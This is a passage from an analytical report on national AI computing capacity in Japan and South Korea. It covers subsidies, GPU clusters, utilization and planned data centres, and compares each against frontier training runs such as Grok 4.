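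Several awards closely match this ceiling, which suggests how much capacity the companies proposed. GMO's ¥1.93 billion is what METI would pay a large company for 0.75 exaflops, the smallest project it accepted. KDDI's award matches 4 exaflops at the same rate, and Highreso's matches 2 exaflops at the rate for smaller companies. If built with H100s, these projects would range from about 750 to 4,000 GPUs. GMO planned to spend ¥10 billion on GPU servers, according to GMO Internet Group's *Update to Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets (GPU Servers)* (2024). The ceiling explains why the subsidy covers only about a fifth of that purchase.

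Sakura had the largest plan of the first five. According to TrendForce, it planned to invest around ¥100 billion to buy about 8,000 more GPUs by December 2027, bringing its total to around 10,000. The new GPUs would provide 16.9 exaflops. If Sakura joined all of them in one cluster, they could do about 8.8×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or a little over a sixth of Grok 4's training compute.

Subsidy recipients must plan to serve at least 100 users, charge less than the market price for similar computers and manage the service mainly from Japan. METI also requires them to maintain at least 0.75 exaflops of capacity for projects opening by September 2025 and 7.5 exaflops for later ones. The underlying policy, METI's *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて...取組方針* (2023), requires recipients to keep the computers in service for at least three years. If METI withdraws its approval, a recipient may have to repay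 the subsidy.

These conditions let a company spread its GPUs across several small sites, because METI counts the minimum capacity across everything the company offers. The ministry also favoured applicants that would offer as much capacity as possible to developers outside their own corporate group. These terms suit the aim of giving many Japanese startups access to GPUs, but they don't suit a very large training run, because a company with 100 customers can't easily give its whole cluster to one of them for three months at a discount.

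Sakura, KDDI and Highreso have since agreed to use each other's GPUs and refer customers to one another, according to Data Center Dynamics. This could raise occupancy, since one company's idle machines could serve another's customers, but it would not give any customer a larger cluster because the GPUs would still be on separate networks.

### The national target

METI aims for generative AI developers to have 60 exaflops of computing capacity in total by March 2028, the end of fiscal 2027. In *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, the METI official Akimoto (2025) reported that Japan had about 9.8 exaflops under the approved plans in March 2025 and expected the country to reach the target on time. Highreso began renting out H200s in December 2024, GMO decided in May 2025 to buy more H200s, and Sakura added B200s that August.

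If METI meets its target of 60 exaflops in full, and every subsidized GPU in Japan works on one model, the country would still need more than five months to repeat Grok 4's training. The speed roughly doubles to 120 exaflops at 8-bit precision, which gives 3.1×10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 30 per cent efficiency. In practice, no one can combine the GPUs for a single training run, because they belong to at least six operators and span several generations.

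The scheme also needs customers who can afford the GPUs. METI pays part of developers' computing bills through a separate programme called GENIAC, which had selected 53 projects in three rounds by November 2025. In the first round, in 2024, the subsidies paid for time on Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, probably because Japan had too little suitable capacity of its own. From the second round, METI let developers choose any provider. For the fourth round, which it planned to start in July 2026, METI ruled out buying computing time from public research institutes and national universities, so the money supports commercial clouds.

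### ABCI 3.0

That rule excludes ABCI 3.0, Japan's main public machine for AI research. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has run it at Kashiwa, near Tokyo, since January 2025, and it is open to universities, companies and public bodies. Its 6,128 H200 GPUs form a single cluster. In 100 days it could do about 3.1×10^25 FLOP, or 6 per cent of Grok 4's training compute.

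A run of that size would stop all other work on ABCI for more than three months. Other public machines could not easily take on the displaced projects, because they are already short of capacity. Japan's education and science ministry (MEXT) runs a network that shares the computers of universities and research institutes. In February 2026 the ministry judged that the network's current capacity could not meet the surge in demand from scientists using AI (MEXT, 2026).

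### SoftBank's growing platform

SoftBank has the best-documented private clusters in Japan. It began in September 2023 with about 2,000 Ampere GPUs, which gave it 0.7 exaflops. In October 2024 it added about 4,000 next-generation Hopper GPUs and reached 4.7 exaflops, with a target of 25.7, according to SoftBank (2024).

The largest single expansion came on 22 July 2025, when SoftBank installed more than 4,000 B200s. SoftBank (2025) described the result as the world's largest DGX SuperPOD with B200s. A SuperPOD is a complete cluster that Nvidia designs and connects with its fastest networking. The whole platform passed 10,000 GPUs and 13.7 exaflops. Fewer than half of those GPUs were Blackwells, and the other two generations are much slower.

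On 22 December 2025 SoftBank opened another system, built from Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 racks. It started with 1,224 GPUs in 17 racks of 72, and SoftBank designed it to grow to more than 4,000 GPUs and 10.6 exaflops (SoftBank, 2025). Together with the 13.7 exaflops from July, the finished system would give SoftBank 24.3 exaflops, close to its target of 25.7.

The B200 SuperPOD could do about 4.7×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, a little under a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, so repeating that run would take it nearly three years. If SoftBank could combine every GPU it had at the end of 2025, the total would be about 8.5×10^25 FLOP in the same time. A full-sized GB200 system would raise that to 1.2×10^26, a quarter of what Grok 4 took. These machines are useful for training mid-sized Japanese language models, which is what the SuperPOD's first user, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, does.

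SoftBank also wants outside customers, as its METI subsidy requires. In May 2026 it offered a trial version of a GPU rental service that includes the GB200 system and planned a full launch for October, according to w.media's *SoftBank to launch AI data center GPU cloud in Japan* (2026). The more successful the service is, the harder it will be to free the machines for a single long run.

### Sakai and Tomakomai

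SoftBank planned two large data centres in Japan with room for much bigger clusters. In Sakai, near Osaka, it bought part of a former Sharp display factory for a data centre of about 150 megawatts (MW), due to start operating in 2026. The other, in Tomakomai on the northern island of Hokkaido, was due to open with about 50 MW by March 2027 and later expand to more than 300 MW.

Power would not limit Sakai or Tomakomai for a while. SoftBank's roughly 5,200 Blackwell GPUs need only about 15 MW. At the 5.1 kW per Rubin GPU in Noetra's plan, 150 MW at Sakai could support about 29,000 Rubins, enough for 1.3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. Tomakomai's 300 MW could support about 59,000, enough for 2.7×10^27 FLOP in the same time, which is close to the top of the estimated range for the largest training run finished in 2026.

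Those numbers are what the sites could hold, and SoftBank has not promised to fill them that way. An operator can divide a 150 MW building among dozens of customers or use it mainly for inference. SoftBank's GPU purchases in Japan so far suggest something much smaller than a 29,000-GPU training cluster.

### SoftBank's bets abroad

SoftBank Corp., which builds these clusters, is a mobile phone operator. Its parent, SoftBank Group, is an investment company that has put far more money into American AI. News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers* reported in November 2026 that the group's commitments to OpenAI alone total ¥10 trillion. METI covers up to a third of the cost of SoftBank's domestic platform, according to Asia Business Daily's *One-Third Support for AI Supercomputer Development Costs*. The maximum subsidy is ¥42.1 billion, which at that rate implies a total project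 cost of roughly ¥126 billion, about an eightieth of the group's commitments to OpenAI.

SoftBank Group lost ¥768 billion between April and September 2026, and about ¥600 billion of that came from reassessing its plans for data centres in the United States. Its chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the group would keep to its long-term vision.

The loss belongs to the parent, so it doesn't have to delay Sakai, Tomakomai or Noetra. It could make steady, subsidized projects at home look more attractive. But it also makes the group less likely to pay for a gigawatt site in Japan on its own, and no other Japanese company has shown a comparable willingness to spend on AI.

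### Noetra's money and its cluster

Through Noetra, METI is trying to concentrate resources that its cloud subsidies spread across several projects. According to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026), the ministry calls the project FRONTia and has made ¥387.3 billion of a possible ¥1 trillion available for fiscal 2026, with later payments tied to progress. Noetra could therefore receive more than three times as much in that one year as METI approved for all six cloud projects in 2024.

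Construction of Noetra's cluster starts in April 2027, after fiscal 2026 ends. Until the cluster opens, the company will use GPUs from providers in Japan, but this can account for only a small part of the first year's ¥387.3 billion in funding. At around $4 per GPU-hour, renting all of SoftBank's B200s for a full year would cost about $140 million, or 6 per cent of that amount. Much of the rest probably goes towards ordering hardware and preparing a site.

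The planned hardware is a single cluster. Tom's Hardware gives its size as 382 racks, which at 72 GPUs per rack makes 27,504 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA will connect them with its own Ethernet networking and also supply 13,750 central processors (NVIDIA, 2026).

Noetra and its four leading shareholders gave the construction and opening dates in a joint announcement in July 2026, but didn't name a location. Tu (2026), in *SoftBank leads Japan's sovereign AI push, with Foxconn eyeing the compute backbone*, identified Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of the world's AI servers, as a likely infrastructure partner. Because this falls short of a contract, Noetra's cluster still belongs among the announced projects, although it is further along than most of them because it has public funding for the first year.

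### When the models arrive

Noetra and AIST intend to release their first model as early as fiscal 2026 and an improved one every year after, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). They will have to train the early models on rented clusters. If Noetra had SoftBank's whole B200 SuperPOD for 100 days, it could train one model with about 4.7×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

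The large cluster matters most for the model that Noetra plans for fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029. If the cluster opens on schedule in June 2028, Noetra will have about ten months to get it working, run experiments, and train and test the model. A six-month delay would leave time for a short training run at best, or push the model into the next fiscal year. By fiscal 2030, the last date on Noetra's roadmap, the Rubins will have been in use for two years and newer chips will be on sale.

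NVIDIA calls Noetra's future models "open", but its more detailed promise is that Noetra will make the pretrained weights "broadly available to domestic model developers and enterprises". That doesn't include foreign companies, which can normally use open weights too. According to the joint announcement, Noetra will make its models available externally and release them in stages, which could mean either domestic or worldwide access. The difference may not matter much to Japanese industry, but it would matter to researchers elsewhere who hope for a new open model from outside the United States and China.

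### How Japan's clusters compare with the frontier

Noetra's cluster could repeat Grok 4's training run in 40 days at 30 per cent efficiency, or in 60 days at 20 per cent.

The table compares Japan's main clusters with Grok 4 and the projected frontier. For the running systems and the GB200 expansion, the last column uses the end-of-2026 projection of 5.6×10^27 FLOP. For Noetra, it uses 2.4×10^28 FLOP, about halfway between the projections for the ends of 2027 and 2028.

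| Cluster | Status | GPUs | 100-day capacity (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute | Share of the projected frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | Running | 6,128 H200 | 3.1×10^25 | 6% | 0.6% |
| SoftBank B200 SuperPOD | Running | 4,000 B200 | 4.7×10^25 | 9% | 0.8% |
| SoftBank GB200 system | Running (size in December 2025) | 1,224 GB200 | 1.6×10^25 | 3% | 0.3% |
| The same system, expanded | Planned | About 4,200 GB200 | 5.5×10^25 | 11% | 1% |
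| Noetra | Planned for June 2028 | 27,500 Rubin | 1.2×10^27 | 250% | 5% |

Noetra, in the last row, would alone have about four times the 8-bit speed of METI's whole 60-exaflop target, mostly because Rubin is much faster than earlier chips. It would still open at about a twentieth of the projected frontier. To match that frontier in mid-2028, Japan would need around 530,000 Rubins in one cluster and 2.7 gigawatts to run them.

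A run of 3×10^27 FLOP, the top of the estimated range for 2026, is a more realistic ambition. Noetra's cluster could complete it in eight months, within the nine months that Epoch AI considers the longest sensible run. Japan would not need more chips, but 44 investors would have to wait while one model occupied the cluster for most of a year, and they are unlikely to agree unless the government insists. The run would also limit the access to advanced computing that NVIDIA says the site gives organizations across Japan.

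NVIDIA also says the site will support "trillion-parameter-scale" models as it expands, which is less impressive than it sounds. Training a trillion active parameters on as many tokens as Llama 3.1 used would take 9.4×10^25 FLOP, which Noetra's cluster could supply in about eight days. Even SoftBank's SuperPOD has enough raw compute to do it in about 200 days.

### What a larger site would cost

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated in August 2025 that a gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, including the chips. That is about ¥8 trillion to ¥10 trillion at the exchange rate behind Chen's figures. METI's maximum of ¥1 trillion for Noetra would cover between a tenth and an eighth of that cost.

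By the same estimate, public money may not even cover the cluster Noetra has already announced. A 140 MW site at Huang's prices would cost ¥1.1 trillion to ¥1.4 trillion. Noetra must also pay its engineers, collect industrial data and buy electricity. Unless the hardware is cheaper than Huang's figure implies, it will have to raise a good deal from its investors or borrow.

Japan could find more money. According to Akimoto, the government has a framework for at least ¥10 trillion of support to AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030, with about ¥6 trillion in subsidies and research contracts and at least ¥4 trillion in investments, loan guarantees and other finance. The full amount would buy roughly one gigawatt site, but the framework also has to support chip factories, and no official has proposed using it that way.

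A budget of that size could cover a cluster capable of 3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The cluster would need 66,000 Rubins and about 340 MW, and would cost around ¥3 trillion. The obstacle would be persuading the government to spend three times Noetra's maximum on a single machine that starts to fall behind newer chips within a year or two.

### Waiting for the grid

Data centre developers may find electricity harder to secure than money. Japanese utilities extend the grid in response to individual applications, and Akimoto reports that some customers wait more than ten years for a connection. Applicants who are not ready to build can delay others who need the power sooner.

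Noetra can't wait that long, since it wants 140 MW in eighteen months. It will need a site where most of the electrical connection already exists or is well under way, which makes old factories attractive. Sharp's display plant at Sakai used a great deal of power, and SoftBank took over its electrical and cooling equipment along with the buildings. A 150 MW data centre there shows that Japan can power a cluster of Noetra's size, but not that it could quickly power one seven times larger.

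METI's approach to location has changed as the sites have grown. In its 2024 revision of the cloud policy, the ministry wanted to spread data centres around the country and link them into distributed clouds. By November 2025 it was designing "GX strategic regions" (for green transformation), where utilities would build power lines ahead of demand so that many large data centres could be built in one place. Local governments were already submitting proposals. These regions would suit a big training cluster much better, but new transmission lines take years to build, so the regions are more likely to help a successor to Noetra than Noetra itself.

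Private developers are also looking for large sites outside the main cities. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs, has announced a $12 billion project at Satsumasendai in the southern prefecture of Kagoshima, where development should begin in late 2026 and could eventually reach one gigawatt. At Huang's estimated cost per gigawatt, $12 billion would pay for 200 to 240 MW, so the budget probably doesn't include enough chips to use the full gigawatt.

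## South Korea's agreement for 260,000 Nvidia GPUs

South Korea's government and four of the country's largest companies plan to install 260,000 Nvidia GPUs in total, more than nine times as many as Noetra wants for its cluster. A year after they announced the plan, 13,100 of those GPUs were in service. The government had paid for all 13,100, and the largest cluster contained about 4,000.

### What Nvidia and South Korea announced

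Nvidia announced the plan on 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju. President Lee met Huang and the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver there, and said South Korea aimed to become "the epicenter of AI in the Asia-Pacific region", according to Daum's *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI push*.

The split and the purposes in the table come from NVIDIA's press release (2025). The timetables come from the science ministry's answers to parliament a year later, reported by 한 (2026) in *최형두 의원 "정부 GPU 26만장 중 81%는 기업 계획…실제 가동 따져야"*.

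| Owner | GPUs | Main purpose | Timetable in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 50,000 | Shared access for researchers, startups and AI companies | Complete by 2028 |
| Samsung | 50,000 | Chip factories and robots | In stages over several years |
| SK Group | 50,000 | Chip factories and an industrial cloud | SK Telecom starts service in stages from 2029 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars and car factories | Details under review |
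| Naver | 60,000 | Cloud services, industrial models and physical AI | No date given |

These round numbers are less precise than they look. Nvidia's press release gives the government "over 50,000" GPUs in one paragraph and "up to 50,000" in another. On Nvidia's blog, Martin's *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution* also uses "up to" for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, and then says SK's site could hold as many as 60,000.

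The chips also vary. Nvidia promised Hyundai 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, but SK's and Naver's plans include the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card meant for simulation, graphics and inference. It has roughly a quarter of the B200's 8-bit speed and lacks the direct high-speed links that large training runs rely on. A company's GPU total is therefore a poorer measure of its training capacity the more of these cards it includes.

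Most of the plan involves no binding commitment to the South Korean government, although Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea’s AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors* described "landmark deals". The science ministry told parliament that the companies' 210,000 GPUs, 81 per cent of the total, came from plans each company had announced for itself. None had signed an agreement with the government or given it a firm commitment. The ministry could not provide annual figures because the companies either had not decided on them or considered them trade secrets. Some companies may have private orders with Nvidia, but in its press release Nvidia classes its expectations about partners as forward-looking statements, which it does not guarantee.

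Hyundai's budget is another reason for caution, because it may not cover 50,000 GPUs. Nvidia put the investment at about $3 billion, which also has to pay for two technology centres. At the price per GPU that the government paid in its first purchase, the GPUs alone would cost about $4.2 billion.

The government's commitment to 50,000 GPUs is firmer, but not new. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in August 2025 that he planned to secure 50,000 GPUs by 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *Baek Kyunghoon*. The government has since brought the date forward to 2028, so the summit mainly added the companies' plans.

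Huang's brief resignation in November 2026 raised doubts about the supply. On 13 November, Bae wrote on Facebook that Nvidia had confirmed its commitment to deploy up to 260,000 GPUs, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026). Park Yun-kyu, head of the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which runs the government's GPU programme, said Nvidia had promised to carry out the projects in the 2026 and 2027 budgets as planned (이, 2026, *정부, 내년 첨단 GPU 1.6만장 푼다…저활용 물량 회수·재배분*). Park's narrower assurance is probably more reliable than the general confirmation because it covers budgeted purchases.

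### What has arrived

The government made its first purchase with a supplementary budget in 2025. It spent about ₩1.46 trillion ($1.1 billion) on roughly 13,000 GPUs at three cloud companies, according to *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies. NHN Cloud hosts 7,656 B200s, Kakao hosts 2,424 B200s and Naver Cloud hosts 3,056 H200s. The three companies keep 2,680 of these GPUs for their own use, which leaves 10,456 for the government to hand out.

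The largest cluster, at NHN Cloud's site in Seoul, has 510 servers with eight B200s each, or 4,080 GPUs, about as many as SoftBank's B200 SuperPOD in Japan. The rest of the government's B200s form two clusters of 255 servers each, one at NHN Cloud and the other at Kakao. The ministry could therefore give one developer about 4,000 GPUs for a single run, but not all 10,456.

In June 2026 the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a second purchase of 9,704 GPUs, costing ₩2.08 trillion. According to *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026), 7,688 are B300s, a later Blackwell with about the same 8-bit speed as the B200. The other 2,016 are Rubins, which Naver and Samsung SDS will share equally.

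Each company's 1,008 Rubins would fill just 14 racks. If connected as one cluster, they could do about 4.6×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, nearly as much as NHN Cloud's 4,080 B200s. The government plans to use all the Rubins and 4,360 of the B300s itself, and leave the remaining B300s to the cloud companies.

The ministry's answers to parliament show how far each part of the government's share had got by early October 2026.

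| Part of the government's share | GPUs | Status on 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 purchase | 13,100 | In service |
| Sixth national supercomputer | 8,500 | Under installation |
| 2026 purchase, delivered | 2,608 | Under installation |
| 2026 purchase, undelivered | 7,096 | Due between October 2026 and February 2027 |

The ministry says it has "secured" about 35,000 of its 50,000 GPUs, but this figure includes GPUs under contract or on order. The ministry also counts each undelivered new chip as more than one GPU, based on its speed relative to a B200. Without that conversion, the total is about 32,000, of which about two-fifths are in service.

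The ministry's reported spending is also ahead of deliveries. By the end of August it counted 80 per cent of the 2026 budget as spent, although the cloud companies had received only half the contract price, as an advance. By 8 October, 27 per cent of the GPUs had arrived. 한 reports that Choi Hyung-du, the opposition lawmaker who obtained the data, wants separate public figures for GPUs under contract, delivered and running.

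Nobody has published a count of deliveries to Samsung, SK, Hyundai or Naver under their own part of the plan, so the confirmed total in service is 5 per cent of the 260,000, or about 9 per cent including GPUs still being installed.

The supercomputer, which will mainly serve researchers, is late. A government plan from April 2025, posted by the University of Seoul (2025), scheduled it for the first half of 2026. At Hopper speeds, its 8,500 GPUs could do about 4.4×10^25 FLOP in 100 days, so even it probably won't allow a much larger run than NHN Cloud's cluster does.

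The price per GPU nearly doubled, from about ₩111 million in the first purchase to ₩214 million in the second, partly because memory and storage prices rose. Much of the remaining increase is due to the second purchase's Rubin GPUs, each of which has almost four times the computing power of a B200. Measured by 8-bit performance, both purchases cost roughly ₩130 million per B200 equivalent. GPU counts therefore understate the computing power added by the second purchase and overstate that of the first, which included older H200s.

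### Why half the government's capacity was idle

The government hoped to open the first GPUs to users in October 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*, but it didn't invite applications until 22 December. Companies pay 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, and universities and research institutes pay nothing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. The first users received their GPUs in February 2026, followed by ministries' own projects in April and the national competition to build foundation models in August.

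By September, only 51.8 per cent of 10,104 allocated GPUs were in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*, which cited the news agency Newsis. These were 7,848 B200s and 2,256 H200s. The government has a few hundred more GPUs available, probably in spare servers.

The ministry's own figure for September is nearly identical, at 51.5 per cent, but it is a monthly average. It could mean that about half the GPUs sat unused all month, or that every GPU ran about half the time and sat idle while its users prepared data, fixed bugs or planned another experiment.

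The ministry replied that even experienced users reach only 50 to 60 per cent utilization. Utilization had also risen steadily from 26.8 per cent in March. The 2025 GPUs took about six months to get from contract to allocation and another five to reach 50 per cent utilization, so some of the low average came from new users learning to run the machines.

Another cause was that the ministry had reserved 2,232 GPUs, over a fifth of the government's pool, for the teams in the national model competition. The teams didn't use them before August, and the ministry eventually gave them to companies and researchers instead.

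Demand may be a more lasting problem. In February 2026 the Korean AI and software industry association, KOSA, warned there was too little practical demand for the planned number of GPUs. It said GPUs have a useful life of three to five years and could end up as "scrap metal" if the government didn't use them heavily from the start, according to Venture Square's *KOSA, ‘공공부문 GPU 활용 전략 보고서’ 발간*. KOSA has an interest here, since it also asked the government to buy more Korean AI and spend more on software, which its members sell. The rise to 51.5 per cent suggests KOSA was too pessimistic about the first 10,000 GPUs, but the government still has tens of thousands to add.

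GPUs are also underused in a separate public programme that rents computing time mainly for small companies and startups. 남 and 한 (2026) report in *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* that 70 per cent of the programme's GPUs ran at less than 50 per cent utilisation.

For 2027, NIPA plans to favour applicants who already have their training data and staff in place. A project that uses 20 per cent or less of its GPU capacity for the first two months must submit a plan for using more. If usage still doesn't improve, NIPA can take the GPUs back after a review (최, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "모두의 AI, 산업 플랫폼으로"⋯KTX 예매 등 AI 에이전트 연계*). The threshold is so far below average usage that the rule will catch only projects that have almost stopped. Checking applicants beforehand will probably help more.

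Because occupancy is low, the government could free a cluster for a large training run with less disruption than if every GPU were busy. But the 10,104 GPUs serve 215 projects, an average of 47 GPUs each, and the GPUs sit idle at different times. To run one big job, NIPA would have to move many of those users off NHN Cloud's cluster and keep it clear for months.

### The National AI Computing Center

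The government also wants a large site of its own, the National AI Computing Center, but two tenders to build it in May and June 2025 attracted no bids, partly because the original terms gave public investors a majority stake. In July Bae promised companies as much autonomy as possible in the project, according to Financial News' *Baekyeonghun Minister, "AI Data Center Must Secure Price Competitiveness"* (2025). He later said companies had also worried about low profits.

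The ministry tried again in September 2025 and received one bid, from a consortium led by Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company. Naver Cloud, Kakao, KT and Samsung Electronics are also members. The consortium proposed a site at Haenam, in the country's far southwest. In June 2026 it set up a joint company with the government and a public investment fund, the National Growth Fund, to build and run the centre. Samsung SDS is the largest shareholder.

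Construction of the National AI Computing Centre in Haenam began on 3 August 2026. The ministry aims to have 15,000 advanced AI chips there by 2028, and Samsung SDS will offer some computing from one of its existing data centres in 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*. NIPA expects service at Haenam to start at the end of 2028, though the April 2025 plan had aimed for 2027.

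Money Today (2026) reported that the figure of 15,000 chips was a target from the original proposal, which assumed GPUs such as the B200, and that the operators will choose models and quantities later. The power supply is a better guide to the centre's size. *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공* (한, 2026) reports that it will be 40 MW.

Forty megawatts is about enough to power 15,000 B200s, which could do 1.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. At Noetra's 5.1 kW per chip, the same supply would support only about 7,800 Rubins, but they could do 3.5×10^26 FLOP in that time. Choosing Rubins would therefore double the computing but leave the centre short of its target of 15,000 GPUs. In a single cluster, the Rubins could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 140 days, compared with more than nine months for the B200s.

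The budget of more than ₩2.5 trillion over five years looks sufficient. It is about $1.9 billion at the exchange rate in the OECD entry, close to the $2.0 billion to $2.4 billion that Huang's estimate implies for 40 MW.

Two of the centre's other goals make such a run less likely. Part of the 15,000 will be Korean neural processing units (NPUs), chips designed for AI calculations, and the April 2025 plan aimed for Korean chips to make up half the total by 2030. Developers can't easily combine NPUs with Nvidia GPUs in one training run, because the two kinds of chip need different software and networks. Like METI's subsidized clouds in Japan, the centre will also offer discounts and vouchers to startups, small companies and universities, which need many small allocations.

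### What the GPUs could train

The table applies the 100-day formula to each South Korean total as if it were one cluster. It assumes B200s unless another chip is listed.

| Hardware | Status | 100-day capacity (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 260,000 GPUs | Hypothetical | 3.0×10^27 | 610% |
| Naver's 60,000 | Announced | 7.0×10^26 | 140% |
| Another owner's 50,000 | Announced | 5.8×10^26 | 117% |
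| Haenam with 7,800 Rubins | Under construction, chips undecided | 3.5×10^26 | 71% |
| Haenam with 15,000 B200s | Under construction, chips undecided | 1.7×10^26 | 35% |
| NHN Cloud's 510 servers | Running | 4.8×10^25 | 10% |

The training run in the top row would be at the upper end of the estimated range for the largest run finished in 2026, and more than half the projected frontier at the end of that year, which is presumably why the number impressed people. But to reach it, the five owners would have to put all their GPUs at one site with 650 to 780 MW of power, connect them, and stop all other work on them for 100 days.

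The companies have little reason to lend out their GPUs for a long run. Samsung wants its GPUs to simulate chip factories and speed up the calculations for printing circuits, so lending them out for three months would delay improvements to its main product. Hyundai needs computing for self-driving cars, and it and Samsung may prefer to keep some machines close to their factories. SK and Naver plan to sell computing to others, so a long run would displace paying customers. The government could offer compensation, but without contracts it has no obvious right to use any of these GPUs.

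A large training run would more realistically use one owner's share of the GPUs. A single cluster of 50,000 B200s could repeat Grok 4's training in 86 days at 30 per cent efficiency, or 129 days at 20 per cent. SK and Naver are the most likely to attempt a run of this size because they train language models and are planning much larger data centres. They would have to buy mainly B200s or better, though, since RTX PRO cards would sharply reduce the capacity.

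Timing reduces the value of these GPUs further. If SK Telecom opened a cluster of 50,000 B200s in 2029, it would have about 2 per cent of the capacity projected for the frontier at the end of 2028. It would surely buy newer chips by then, and 50,000 Rubins would raise the share to about 8 per cent.

The government may get a usable cluster sooner through its next purchase. The 2027 budget proposal includes ₩3.85 trillion for 10,000 next-generation GPUs. If these are Rubins and the ministry puts them all in one cluster, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 110 days. So far the ministry has divided each purchase among three companies. This encourages competition and gives the ministry several suppliers, but it limits the size of any one cluster. Ten thousand Rubins would need about 51 MW, more than Haenam will have, so keeping them together would require a larger site, perhaps one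 of the campuses that SK, GS and Naver are planning.

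## South Korea's planned gigawatt data centres

The campuses that SK, GS and Naver are planning would be far larger than anything the South Korean government has bought. GS, an energy and construction group, began building one in November 2026. The first phase of that campus could have more than 200 times the computing power of NHN Cloud's 4,080 GPUs, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in five days. But GS has not named a tenant or a power supplier, and the three companies' schedules cover less than half of what the government wants by 2029.

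### The plan of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 the government announced three "megaprojects", in chips, physical AI and AI data centres. The data centre project aims for 8.4 gigawatts (GW) by 2029 and 18.4 GW by 2035. ZDNet Korea's *AI 데이터센터 국가전략사업화 시동* (2026) reports that the first phase comprises 5 GW for SK at Ulsan and other regional hubs, 2.4 GW for GS at Donghae, and 1 GW for Naver at Sejong and elsewhere. SK would lead the remaining 10 GW.

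South Korea had at least 325 data centres running in 2024, with a combined capacity of just over 2 GW (손, 2026, *수요 불분명 '3대 메가' 데이터센터, 35년까지 9배 확장?*). The first phase would add four times that capacity in three and a half years.

The government expects the first phase to cost about ₩550 trillion, or $356 billion at the June exchange rate, and both phases to cost more than ₩1,000 trillion. The larger figure is imprecise, because SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, expects to spend about ₩1,000 trillion on SK's 15 GW alone, as 고 (2026) reported in *SK, '2100조 투자' 승부수*. The first phase would cost about $42 billion per gigawatt, somewhat less than Huang's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion including chips. Buildings alone would cost far less, so the budget must include most of the GPUs.

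Kan and colleagues date the plan to July and put it at $919 billion, which almost certainly includes chip factories. On the same day in June, the government announced an ₩800 trillion chip production base, according to MLex's *South Korea unveils three mega-projects to drive AI-era industrial growth* (2026). That and the first phase of data centres add up to ₩1,350 trillion, or $923 billion at the exchange rate of late July. The $880 billion in James (2026), *South Korea's $880 billion chip and AI plan faces big power and water challenges*, is consistent with the same total at a slightly weaker won. The first phase of data centres is therefore about five times as large as the $75 billion investment plan of June 2025, rather than the twelve times implied by the $919 billion figure. The July date may refer to an AI summit in San Francisco on 24 July, where SK and Naver announced agreements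 with foreign partners.

### What the state contributes

According to 박 (2026), in *정부-SK·GS·네이버, AI 데이터센터 지역별 구축 박차*, the companies have to raise the ₩550 trillion themselves, from their own funds and outside investors. The presidential office also describes the investment as coming from SK, GS and Naver. Herald Business attributes it to the government, but the sum is about three-quarters of the national budget for 2026.

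The state mainly contributes permits, land, water and power lines. In May 2026 the National Assembly passed a special law on AI data centres, which combines the permits into one procedure and sets time limits for decisions. The law also relaxes building standards and gives sites outside the Seoul region special treatment in the grid impact assessment, which checks whether the grid can supply a large new user. The government has promised to add tax support later.

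Approvals have moved quickly so far. GS signed an agreement with the province and city in July 2026, and by late November it had completed the grid assessment, the building permit process and the residents' briefings.

Direct subsidies could cause trouble abroad. Korea Pro's *South Korea seeks to turn AI data center investment into new export growth* (2026) says Washington is scrutinizing government support for exports, and South Korea hopes to sell much of this computing to foreign customers.

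### GS at Donghae

Donghae, on the east coast, is the first of the plan's gigawatt sites to reach construction. According to *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도* (장, 2026), GS is building the campus in two phases of 1.2 GW each. The first phase consists of 700 megawatts (MW) in the Bukpyeong industrial complex and 500 MW on additional land. GS plans to finish 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the phase during 2029.

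This timetable allows about a year and a half for the first 100 MW and about as long for the next 1,100 MW. The larger second stage is possible because builders can work on many halls at once. Construction at Abilene, Oracle's site for OpenAI in Texas, began in 2024, and the site had 824 MW of IT power by late 2026. But GS has never built a data centre of this size, and a delay of six months or a year wouldn't be surprising.

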